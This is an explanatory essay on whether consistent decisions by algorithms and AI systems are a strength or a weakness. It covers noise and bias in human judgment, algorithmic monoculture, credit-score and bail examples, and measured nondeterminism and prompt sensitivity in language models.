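# Is perfect decision consistency a virtue or a vulnerability for deployed AI?

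## What does it mean for an AI system to decide consistently?

Companies and public agencies use software to make or guide decisions about people, such as who gets an interview, a loan or a place in a care programme. One of the main arguments for the software is consistency. Two loan officers may disagree about an applicant, and one officer may disagree with her own decision from last week, but a program ought to give the same answer when it receives the same application twice. Critics reply that an answer that never varies has its own drawbacks. The two sides often mean different things by "consistent", which can describe at least four properties of a decision system. A system can have one of these properties and lack another.

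For example, the government-sponsored American company Fannie Mae buys home loans from lenders, so lenders care a good deal about which loans it will accept. Its *General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026) sets, with a few exceptions, a minimum credit score of 620 for fixed-rate loans assessed by a person rather than a program. An applicant with a score of 620 is then assessed on other requirements, such as the size of her debts and her down payment, while an applicant with 619 is not considered further.

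According to WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025), lenders use Desktop Underwriter (DU), Fannie Mae's automated system, for most of their loans. DU takes in the application and the credit report, estimates the risk that the borrower will fall behind on payments, and returns a recommendation. It no longer has a minimum credit score, and since November 2025 it has applied a cut-off to its own risk estimate.

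Both procedures are classifiers, meaning they sort cases into categories such as accept and reject, here by comparing a score with a threshold. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) write such a rule as f(x) = 1[s(x) ≥ t], where s(x) is the score of case x and t is the threshold. The function equals 1 (accept) if the score reaches the threshold and 0 (reject) otherwise. In the manual rule, s is the credit score and t is 620. A "consistent" decision holds fixed the scoring method, the threshold and the facts about the applicant. If any of these changes, the decision may change too, even if nobody has made a mistake.

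A rule of this kind is a deterministic policy, in which the same input always produces the same output. A randomised policy draws its output at random from a chosen distribution. For example, a lender might accept everyone scoring above 660, reject everyone below 620, and hold a lottery in between, with odds that rise with the score. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes classifiers in general as maps from people to probabilities of each outcome. A deterministic policy is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. The lottery lender also has a fixed rule that it can write down in advance, even though its outcomes vary.

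### Four kinds of consistency

Repeatability, the simplest of the four, means that the same system gives the same answer when it is given the same case again. The 620 rule is repeatable almost by definition, because it only compares two whole numbers. Repeatability is less certain for a model that computes its score from thousands or billions of learned numbers, called weights. Computers round as they multiply and add, so the total of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Both the rounding and the order vary across chips and software. Zhang and Chu therefore count the arithmetic as part of the decision rule, since two machines with the same weights, inputs and threshold may still be evaluating different functions.

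If the arithmetic shifts a score s by δ, however, the decision can flip only for people whose scores were already within that distance of the threshold t, meaning |s − t| ≤ |δ|. With a threshold of 0.5 and a shift of 0.0001, one machine may accept an applicant at 0.49995 whom another rejects, but both would reject an applicant at 0.48.

Measuring repeatability is slightly more complex for AI agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task several times, take the share p of runs that succeed, and compute (2p − 1)². The result is 1 when every run ends the same way and 0 when half of them succeed. They also check whether the agent took similar steps and used similar resources, since two runs can reach the same outcome by different paths. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026)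 extends the question about repeated runs to ordinary classifiers.

A decision process can also be unrepeatable even when the model it uses is repeatable. Where software only advises, a person still makes the decision, and *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely tested whether differences between models' outputs carry through to that decision.

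Similar treatment involves comparing two people. Dwork and colleagues start from a distance d(x, y) that measures how different two people are for a given task, and require that their chances of each outcome differ by no more than that distance: D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y), where Mx is the set of chances that person x faces and D measures the gap between two such sets. Suppose a regulator puts borrowers with credit scores of 619 and 620 a distance of 0.02 apart, on a scale from 0 to 1. If D is the difference in probability, their chances of clearing the hurdle may differ by at most two percentage points. Under the 620 rule they differ by 100 points, so the rule fails to treat similar people similarly even though it is perfectly repeatable.

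A lender who flips a coin for every applicant, by contrast, meets the condition trivially because everyone faces the same chances, but nobody can count on getting the same answer twice. Whether a lender meets the condition usually depends on the distance measure, which somebody has to choose. Dwork and colleagues call justifying that choice one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and want the measure to be public and open to revision.

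A system is stable under retraining if a person would get the same answer from a new version of the model. Lenders retrain models as fresh data come in, and a different sample of past borrowers can produce a different rule. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) measures this stability as self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same learning process, each with its own training set of equal size, agree about the same person. If a share p of the possible models would accept her, two models drawn at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This probability is 0.82 at p = 0.9 and reaches its minimum of 0.5 at p = 0.5. It is the agents' score on another scale, half of 1 + (2p − 1)², but here the training data vary instead of the run. A model can therefore give the same answers on every rerun and still have a successor that reverses many of them.

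Even without new data, an applicant's result may depend on which of several competing models the lender happened to install. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) uses the term predictive multiplicity for problems where competing models are about equally good overall but give some individuals conflicting predictions. Models can also differ internally without disagreeing about anyone. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) separate differences in the models' coefficients from differences in their predictions for a given person. Only the differences in predictions matter to that person.

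Changing a rule by hand affects an applicant in much the same way as retraining a model. Fannie Mae's *DU Version 12.0 November Update* (2025) removed the minimum credit score of 620 for loan files that lenders created on or after 16 November 2025. If two single borrowers had identical finances and scores of 610, and the lender opened one file on the 15th and the other on the 16th, the first would fail the credit-score minimum and the second would go on to DU's risk assessment, where it might also fail. DU could have been fully repeatable on both days and still have treated the two borrowers differently.

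Agreement across institutions means that different lenders or employers give the same applicant the same answer. Fannie Mae lets lenders order either of two kinds of credit score, classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0. Suppose a borrower has 615 on one and 628 on the other. Two lenders who strictly apply the manual 620 rule can disagree about her if they order different scores, even though each gives her the same answer every time she asks. If both send her file through DU instead, they should get the same recommendation because they are using the same system.

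In *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026), an interview with researchers who studied a screening vendor, the economist Sarah Bana warns job seekers that further applications through identical pipelines bring no new evaluation. But employers that share a model can still make different decisions. They can set different thresholds. They can also hire down a common ranking, and Hedden and Raghavan (2026) observe in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the runner-up at one firm may then be the first choice at the next. A shared algorithm can also be randomised.

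### Noise, bias and correlated errors

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) defines noise as variability in judgments that should be identical, as when two doctors diagnose identical patients differently or an official decides one way in the morning and another in the afternoon. Bias is the average error of a set of judgments. People also use "bias" to mean unequal treatment of social groups, but that is a group disparity and needs to be measured separately. A court system can have both noise and bias. Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* contrasts judges whose sentences for the same crime range from a month to seven years, which is noise, with judges who consistently punish certain crimes too harshly, which is bias.

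Suppose a score of 640 would correctly reflect the prospects of repayment for one of the lender's applicants. Three loan officers rate her at 600, 640 and 680. Their average is correct, so their ratings of her have noise but no bias. A model that rates her at 610 every time has no noise and a bias of −30. With a threshold of 620, two of the three officers would accept her and the model never would. The comparison can also go the other way. If her correct score were 610, the same two officers would wrongly accept her, while the model, which would then have no bias, would correctly reject her every time.

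When several institutions judge the same person, it also matters whether their errors are independent or correlated. Errors are independent if one lender's mistake about an applicant makes another lender's mistake no more likely, and correlated if the mistakes tend to fall on the same people. If each of three lenders has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a creditworthy applicant and their errors are independent, the chance that all three reject her is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three use the same model and threshold, it is 20%. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) makes the point that an applicant who seems to get several tries may in effect be getting only one.

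Different models can make correlated errors. Cohen and colleagues separate errors that come from the training data from errors that come from a learning algorithm's internal randomness. If lenders share data that leave out a small group of creditworthy people, models trained separately on those data can reject the whole group. Retraining with fresh randomness will not help much, since nothing in the data distinguishes these people. If a creditworthy applicant is instead rejected because of the algorithm's randomness, a retrained model may well classify the applicant correctly.

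Every lender should reject an applicant who cannot afford the loan, so a shared rejection is not always a shared error. The researchers in Smith's interview compare the share of applicants whom every employer rejected with the share expected if the models had decided independently. A gap between the two shows that the decisions are correlated, but we would also need evidence about the applicants' merits to show that the mistakes are.

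### Consistent, correct, predictable

None of these four properties makes a decision correct. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. The coach may apply this rule without a single lapse, but that won't make the team faster. The chapter also describes a more realistic failure, in a system for allocating state-paid caregivers. An assessor recorded that one person had no foot problems because that person was an amputee. Software that processes such an entry the same way every time will get the case wrong every time. The measure that Rabanser and colleagues use for agents is also designed not to reward correctness. An agent that fails every attempt has p = 0 and gets a perfect score, (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1.

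Predictability is a separate property because it depends on what people outside the system know. Fannie Mae's *Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025) lists the factors DU considers, such as late payments, the debt-to-income ratio and savings left after closing, and mostly indicates which direction counts as riskier, but it does not give the weights. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* describes the assessment and its underlying models as proprietary. A borrower can therefore work out what would help her application but not whether it will succeed, however repeatable DU is. Before November 2025 she could check herself against the published minimum credit score of 620. Fannie Mae expected the change to have a negligible effect on the number of approvals, so the main loss to applicants may be that they can no longer look up this number before applying.

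The gap runs the other way too. A lottery with published odds is completely open, and no entrant knows how it will end.

Engineers give "predictable" a second meaning. For Rabanser and colleagues, a system is predictable if its stated confidence tracks its performance, so that users know when to check its work. They also distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. For example, two agents might each fail a tenth of the time. If one may fail on any task but the other always fails on the same ten out of a hundred, users of the second can learn not to give it those ten.

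### The dispute

Kahneman and colleagues value consistency because they count scatter among judgments of the same case as error. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, applies the argument to government agencies, while granting that algorithms can encode discrimination. Safety engineers also tend to favor consistency, and Rabanser and colleagues cite flight software and reactor protection, where variance is a liability. The opposing worry, which Hedden and Raghavan trace to Kathleen Creel and others, is that replacing many varied judges with a single rule can shut the same person out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan add the concern that one rule gives everyone a single target to game, but they find neither objection compelling. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports a more conditional position, that deliberate variety among models is desirable where uniform outcomes are a greater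 concern than arbitrary individual ones. Much of this depends on facts, including whether deployed systems are repeatable, how much bias remains once the noise is gone, whether people who work out a rule become better borrowers or only look like them, and whether different institutions' mistakes coincide more often than chance would explain. It also depends on the supply of places. If the number of jobs is fixed, as Hedden and Raghavan stress, a shared algorithm changes who goes without one but not how many do.

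## Why does judgment research treat inconsistency as error?

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein start their argument with jobs in which it should not matter who does the work. An insurance customer deals with whichever underwriter is free, and a defendant comes before whichever judge the court assigns. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that judges should be interchangeable and give identical sentences in identical cases. If one judge would give an offender two years and another six, at least one is wrong, and an observer can know this without knowing the right sentence.

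The rest of *Noise* builds on that premise. It argues that professionals' judgments differ from one another more than they suppose, that this variation adds to total error just as bias does, and that a mechanical rule has none of it. A rule can therefore be cruder or more biased than the experts and still be more accurate.

### The error formula

Suppose several people estimate a quantity with a true value, such as the cost of a claim, and let e be the error of one estimate. The average of all the errors is the bias, b. Each error is then the bias plus a deviation, e = b + d, and the deviations average zero by construction. Squaring gives e² = b² + 2bd + d². In the average over all the estimates the middle term disappears, because b is a constant and d averages zero. That leaves

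mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where noise is the standard deviation of the estimates, the square root of the average d².

Bias and noise contribute to error independently. In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman concluded that reducing either one improves accuracy, though the methods for reducing them differ. He thought that nearly all the research, and much of the public conversation, had focused on bias. Noise is easier to measure than bias because an analyst can calculate the scatter from the estimates alone, without knowing the true value.

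Suppose claims adjusters who each handle cases alone have a bias of $5,000 and noise of $20,000. Calculated in thousands of dollars, their mean squared error is 25 + 400 = 425. A rule with no noise and a bias of $15,000 has a mean squared error of 225, little more than half the adjusters' error, even though it is three times as biased. The rule has the larger error only when its bias exceeds about $20,600, since the square root of 425 is about 20.6.

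The company could also get that improvement by keeping its adjusters and averaging their assessments. If two adjusters assess each claim independently, the squared noise halves to 200 and the total falls to 225, the same as the rule's. With four adjusters the total is 125, well below the rule's. *Noise* also recommends this kind of averaging. The company would have to pay extra salaries, though, and averaging does not reduce the bias of 5.

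### Level, pattern and occasion noise

System noise is the total scatter in an organisation's judgments. It consists of level noise, which comes from differences in people's average severity, and pattern noise, which comes from differences in how they respond to particular cases. Pattern noise has a stable part, such as one judge's lasting harshness towards fraud, and a passing part called occasion noise, caused by things like mood or the weather. The squares add up again: system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², and pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise².

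Suppose a court's judges give an average of five years for a certain fraud. Across all crimes, one judge's sentences average a year longer than the court's, which would put her at six. She also takes fraud more seriously than her colleagues do, so her usual sentence for it is eight. On the day of this case she is in a good mood and gives seven. Her departures from the court's average are +1 for level, +2 for stable pattern and −1 for occasion. Her severity is a bias if she is the only judge under study, but across the whole court it is noise, because the court assigns judges to defendants more or less at random.

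The book's full case for algorithms is a case for two kinds of consistency, repeatability and uniformity. Repeatability removes only occasion noise. If an insurer gave each underwriter her own perfectly repeatable program, modelled on her own habits, all the level noise and stable pattern noise would remain. Removing those requires all the underwriters to use the same rule.

### Two noise audits

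A noise audit measures how much many professionals' judgments differ when they assess the same cases separately. In Kahneman and Sibony's best-known audit, an insurance company's underwriters priced the same policies and its claims adjusters valued the same claims. The measure was the difference between two people's figures as a percentage of their average. For instance, quotes of $7,250 and $12,750 differ by $5,500, which is 55% of their $10,000 average.

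That was the median difference for underwriters, and the median for claims adjusters was 43%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The ironically quiet threat plaguing organizations*. The researchers also asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgments, and their median answer was 10%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*.

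Such errors don't cancel out in the company's accounts. If a premium is too high, the customer may go elsewhere, and if it is too low, the company loses money on claims. One senior executive estimated the annual cost at hundreds of millions of dollars, but the audit did not measure it. In a 2016 article, Kahneman and colleagues describe a customer of a financial firm who accidentally sent the same file to two offices. The quotes were so different that the customer took the business to a competitor.

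The audit of federal judges is much better documented. In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) reported ninety-minute interviews, approximately, with 264 active federal district judges in late 1979. Every judge received the same sixteen hypothetical cases of bank robbery or fraud, each described by seven facts, such as the offender's age, his record, the sum involved and whether he had pleaded guilty. The judges could impose any combination of prison, supervision and a fine, and they gave the time the offender should actually serve.

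The researchers then used the answers of 208 judges to divide the variance in the sentences (the average squared distance from the mean) among its sources.

| Source of variance | Whether to imprison | Prison time | Supervised time | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts of the case | 37% | 45% | 1% | 4% |
| The judge's general severity | 10% | 21% | 55% | 38% |
| Interactions | 53% | 34% | 44% | 58% |

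The facts of the case thus explained less than half the variation in prison time. The second row corresponds to level noise. Most of the third is pattern noise, since it comes mainly from judges giving different weight to the same fact. Judges disagreed most about how much more prison time bank robbery deserved than fraud. The average prison term was seven years, and Kahneman and colleagues put the average gap between two randomly chosen judges at 3.5 years.

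Clancy and colleagues warn against reading these figures as exact measures of disparity in real courts. Real files contain more than seven facts, and more information might have led some judges to agree more closely. Each judge also saw each case only once, so the design cannot separate occasion noise from stable pattern noise.

Much of the disagreement was about what punishment is for. When judges were asked about their goals after sentencing, they named different ones for the same offender, and a majority agreed on the goal in only three of the sixteen cases. Judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets tended to give longer terms than those who hoped to rehabilitate him. In a smaller analysis of 116 judges, their views on sentencing, political ideology, region and other background factors together accounted for about 40% of the variance in average prison time. The book counts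 all this as noise, because a defendant's sentence should not depend on the philosophy of the judge he happens to get. But differences in philosophy are very unlike the effects of mood and weather, and a rule that removes them has to adopt one of the philosophies.

Newer evidence from real decisions supports the same conclusion. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. When they matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same outcome 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. Most of the magistrates were individually fairly rule-like, but they followed different rules. For 17 of them, a short decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions)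 could reproduce at least 85% of the magistrate's decisions, once the researchers had set aside cases that no good tree could explain.

### Why simple rules beat experts

A rule that gives everyone the same bad answer would be no improvement, so the argument also depends on evidence that rules are accurate. Psychologists had been collecting such evidence for decades. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared expert judgment with fixed formulas as ways of combining information about a person. In nearly all of the roughly twenty comparisons he had, the formula did at least about as well as the expert.

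One early study compared a formula with psychiatric staff at predicting how patients would respond to shock therapy. The formula clearly did better, even though the staff rated the outcomes at a meeting, which probably made the staff's predictions look better than they were. Some of the formula's inputs were rather impressionistic judgments of the kind clinicians make every day. People could therefore still do the observing, and the formula's advantage came from how it combined their observations. When William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such comparisons in 2000, about half were near ties and only eight clearly favoured the experts.

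Those formulas had usually been fitted to outcomes, so they may have won because they were based on more information. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) removed that advantage. Goldberg used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on a personality test. For each psychologist, he fitted a formula, a weighted sum of the test scores, to predict the psychologist's judgments. The formula was fitted without the correct diagnoses, yet it was generally more accurate than the psychologist it modeled, including on new patients.

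The reason is easiest to see with correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two sets of numbers move together. Any set of judgments can be split into the part that the linear formula reproduces and a remainder. If R is the correlation between the formula and the judge, then

judge's accuracy = R × formula's accuracy + √(1 − R²) × remainder's accuracy

where "accuracy" means correlation with the truth. The remainder holds the judge's lapses and moods, but also any real insight into unusual combinations of symptoms. If it has no relation to the truth, the judge must do worse than her own formula, because R is below 1. At R = 0.8, the remainder has to be at least a third as accurate as the formula before the judge does better. Most of Goldberg's psychologists evidently fell short of that.

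In a 1979 paper on improper linear models, which are weighted sums whose weights nobody has optimised, Robyn Dawes showed how little the weights mattered. On Goldberg's task, the psychologists' judgments had an average correlation of 0.28 with the correct diagnosis. Models of the psychologists reached 0.31, random weights with sensible signs 0.30, equal weights 0.34, and the statistically best weights 0.46. At the University of Oregon, the graduate admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with later faculty ratings of the students, while an equally weighted sum of three facts in the application had a correlation of 0.48. Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing which information to use but bad at combining it.

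Consistency produced only a small part of the improvement on Goldberg's task. Replacing the psychologists with consistent copies of themselves raised the correlation by 0.03, while learning the best weights from real outcomes added another 0.15. The advantage of formulas also varies with conditions. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated an experiment in which laypeople had predicted reoffending about as well as an algorithm, and got nearly the same result. But the algorithms did better on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants got no immediate feedback on whether each prediction was right, and judges rarely get such feedback.

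### Bail decisions and public agencies

A judge deciding on bail must predict what the defendant will do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model to make this prediction and compared it with judges in New York City. The comparison is difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. This let the researchers start with the defendants whom lenient judges released, use the model to select which of them to jail next, and compare the result with the decisions of stricter judges.

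In one simulation, following the model's ranking cut crime by up to 24.7% with as many people jailed as under the judges, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Either gain could be achieved while also reducing racial disparities. A real court might not follow the model's ranking, so the actual effects could differ.

Removing noise was only part of the model's advantage. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2023) also attributes it to lower bias, particularly "Current Offense Bias". Judges gave too much weight to the present charge, so they treated some dangerous defendants with minor charges as safe and some safe defendants with serious charges as dangerous. Strict judges were also strict with everyone, instead of reserving their strictness for the riskiest defendants. An equally consistent model with these habits would have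 done much less good.

Judges might still use relevant information that the model leaves out. To test this, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The results for the other 10% suggest that the remainder in Goldberg's equation, the part of a judge's decisions that the model doesn't explain, is sometimes worth keeping.

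In "Governing by Algorithm?", Sunstein adds that removing noise from government agencies' decisions prevents unequal treatment as well as error. He also says that algorithms can avoid cognitive biases because they rely on statistical predictors instead of mental shortcuts. Discrimination can enter, he writes, through the inputs or through the outcome that the agency has the algorithm predict, and running the algorithm more consistently would not fix either problem.

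### What the formula assumes

The formula measures harm by the square of the error, so an error of 20 counts four times as much as an error of 10. Squaring is convenient and often reasonable, but it affects whether the biased rule or the claims adjusters do more harm. If harm is instead proportional to the error, and the adjusters' errors follow a bell curve, the rule does more harm once its bias exceeds about 16.5, rather than 20.6.

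When a decision depends on a threshold, the method with the lower mean squared error can make more wrong decisions. In the earlier example of three loan officers and a model, the officers' mean squared error is about 1,067 and the model's is 900. But the model always puts the creditworthy applicant below the lender's threshold, while only one of the three officers would reject her.

The formula also counts each case separately, so ten errors of the same size add up to the same total whether they affect ten people or one person ten times. It leaves out the possibility that, in a total over many cases, scatter partly cancels while bias accumulates. It also leaves out people's reactions. In the worked example, the rule's bias stays at 15 however long the rule is used, but if claimants learn which details raise a payout, the bias may drift past 20.6 without any change to the rule.

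### The authors' objections to themselves

Kahneman and his co-authors accept that some noise may not be worth eliminating, and they spend several chapters on objections to reducing it. The simplest is that audits, training and second opinions take time and money, and a teacher can't have five colleagues grade every essay. They reply that noise also causes losses, which organisations overlook because they have never measured them, and that if one remedy takes too much time or money, a less demanding one may do. This reply is persuasive for an insurer with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, but less so for a small office with few cases.

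A second objection is about dignity. People want a hearing from someone who can respond to their particular circumstances, and a rule may make them feel like an entry in a table. The authors accept that this matters, but they think a criminal sentence that depends on chance shows little respect. They add that guidelines and structured assessments reduce noise while leaving the decision to a person.

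The Texas study gives the objection some support. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions fitted none of the good decision trees. When Manchanda and colleagues read the records for a sample of these decisions, every one involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. So some decisions that look inconsistent in a dataset are responses to facts it doesn't record.

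Values also change, and discretion lets some judges act on a new moral view before the law changes, while a strict rule may keep the old view in place. The authors answer that an institution can revise its rules openly, for everyone at once, whereas inconsistent judgments give the benefit of the new view only to people who happen to get a sympathetic judge. This answer assumes that someone will revise the rules.

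The remaining objection is that people can game a consistent rule. If they know exactly what it forbids, they can go right up to the line or find a way around it, and an uncertain penalty may deter them better than a known one. Defenders of consistent rules answer that an institution can repair the rule when people exploit it and raise the penalty if it deters too few. They grant that the danger is real in some settings. How well this works depends on whether the institution can revise its rule faster than people learn to exploit it, a factor the error formula leaves out.

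### Machine learning and noisy data

The book treats everything from a simple hiring rule to artificial intelligence as free of noise. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, objects that this ignores how machine learning works. A learning system derives its rule from examples, whereas in traditional programming a person writes it. When the examples are past human decisions, they contain the noise that the system is supposed to remove. If a court trained a model only on its harshest judges' decisions, the model would apply their severity to everyone.

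The reviewer says such a model could be called noisy, because it has copied noisy judgments, or noiseless, because it copies them the same way every time. On the second description, it has reduced noise by increasing bias, and the reviewer takes this to contradict the book's assumption that bias and noise contribute to error independently. The formula still holds, since it applies to any set of judgments, but an organisation cannot assume that removing noise will leave bias unchanged. In the worked example, a model trained on the panel's most extreme member might reduce the noise from 20 to zero but raise the bias from 5 to 25, increasing the error from 425 to 625.

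Goldberg's experiment suggests that a model can sometimes learn well from noisy examples. His formulas were fitted to the judgments of inconsistent psychologists but still outperformed the psychologists, because a simple model fitted to many cases averages out random lapses. It can't average out a tendency that runs through all the examples. Occasion noise therefore tends to disappear in training, while severity or prejudice shared by the people who supplied the data becomes bias in the model. A very flexible model may memorise the random lapses too, which engineers call overfitting.

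The reviewer also objects to the book's definition of noise as unwanted variation, because it assumes that somebody already knows which variation is unwanted. Criminal sentences should vary with the crime and not with race, but it is less clear whether they should vary with many other factors. The reviewer asks why lenient judges should count as noisy when "average" judges do not. The book also says it should be possible in principle to design an algorithm that ignores race and gender. The reviewer doubts this, because other facts in the data can stand in for both.

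The reviewer grants that algorithms have some advantages. A model that has no information about the weather can't be harsher because of rain. Consistency may also make discrimination easier to prove. In 2011 the US Supreme Court rejected a class action by Walmart employees, partly because they could not show a common direction in decisions that many managers had made at their own discretion. The reviewer suggests that a court might have found the pattern easier to recognise if one model had made those decisions.

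## How consistent are deployed AI systems?

Prisons in Catalonia have used a scoring model called RisCanvi since 2009. Singh and Castillo explain that staff enter 43 facts about an inmate, such as his level of education and his age when he first offended. The model weights and adds them, converts the total into a probability that he will return to prison after release, and uses thresholds to place him at low, medium or high risk. The facts can be out of date, since inmates are supposed to be evaluated every six months and most go longer, but entering the same 43 facts twice will produce the same risk level.

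Many newer systems instead give the case to a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. Older classifiers can usually just give their best prediction. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that language models persistently give different answers to the same question. Wang compared models on standard tests and found that this variation typically added more uncertainty to the comparison than the choice of test questions did.

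### Where a language model's variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The model then uses the text so far, including the new token, to compute the next probabilities, so a chance difference early in an answer can change the rest of it.

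In a 2024 insurance case, US federal judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. It answered yes. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), put the same two questions to ChatGPT-3.5 and it answered no. They traced the difference to phrases in the model's definition that have nothing to do with trampolines. If its list of examples ended with "other features", the model was three times more likely to include the trampoline than to exclude it. If the definition contained the words "ordinary meaning", the model tended to exclude it.

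Users can turn sampling off by setting the "temperature", which controls how random the draw is, to zero. The software then always takes the most probable token, so the model should be a deterministic policy, but in practice it usually isn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, responded 1,000 times at temperature zero to the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

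The cause is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. A computer that works out (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost when it is added to such a large number, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The order varies mainly because the software splits up long sums differently depending on how many requests the server handles together, called the batch size. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because a chip's processors finish their work at unpredictable times. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is not the main reason, since repeating the same large multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time.

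These differences are tiny, and in a scoring model they would matter only to people whose scores are very close to the threshold. But a language model writing a 1,000-token answer chooses a token 1,000 times, and any of those choices could be a near-tie between two tokens. Once a tiny difference changes one choice, the texts diverge.

The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With that change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the system was slower. A test job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 with the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports adding the same approach to SGLang, a widely available program for running language models. An organisation that runs its own model can therefore get exact repeatability if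 it accepts slower answers.

Even then, the guarantee covers only identical text. A loan application has one box for income, so there is more or less one way to enter it. But people can describe the same case to a language model in many ways, and each description is a different input.

Grimmelman and colleagues use a Florida divorce to show how much the format of an answer can affect a model's choice. A prenuptial agreement measured the length of the marriage up to the date when either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the filing, and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. When GPT-3.5's answer took the form "the ___ filing", the word "first" was twice as probable as "second". When it took the form "the date of the ___ filing", "second" was five times as probable as "first". When the researchers made the question multiple-choice,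 most versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 favoured option A, whichever filing it stood for.

Model updates also cause variation. The legal scholars who first tried the divorce question used an earlier OpenAI model, which favoured "second" by more than 100 to 1. Given the same prompt, its successor favoured "first" by more than 2 to 1. OpenAI has since withdrawn the earlier model, so nobody can rerun the original experiment. Wang notes that fixing the random seed, the number that determines the draws, makes results repeatable only for exactly the same model.

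The models in these legal examples were already old when the article came out, and later ones may do better. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, for instance, seemed less sensitive to the order of the options, though swapping the spouses' names changed how often they committed to an answer. Such reversals do happen, but we can't estimate how often from these examples.

### How often answers change

In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how untidy text affects models that judge other text. Each of their 3,822 passages answers a question that invites a stereotype. In one example, two employees are working a double shift, one of them is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked the stamina. The judge decides whether the passage picks one of the two people or neither. The researchers added typos, informal spellings or missing punctuation, and compared each judge's verdict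 with its verdict on the clean text.

The table gives results at the noise level judged closest to real online writing. Typos alone affected about a quarter of the words, and the combined condition altered nearly half.

| Judge | Verdicts changed by typos | Verdicts changed by combined noise | "Neither" became a person (typos) | A person became "neither" (typos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% | 12.3% | 240 | 2 |
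| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 6.3% | 112 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 2.1% | 30 | 24 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.2% | 1.8% | 31 | 9 |

The two 2026 models, GPT-5.4 and Gemma, were much steadier than the 2024 model, Llama. Between 0.7% and 12.3% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge and the type of noise.

The last two columns matter more for the argument about noise and bias. If typos only made the judges erratic, changes in the two directions should roughly cancel out over many passages. They nearly did for GPT-5.4, but Llama's changes went almost entirely one way. Random errors in the input therefore shifted Llama's verdicts systematically, and averaging over more passages would not remove that shift. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge needs the whole passage to conclude that it favours neither person, but may pick one based on a surviving fragment. They measured only whether verdicts changed, not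 whether the original verdicts were right.

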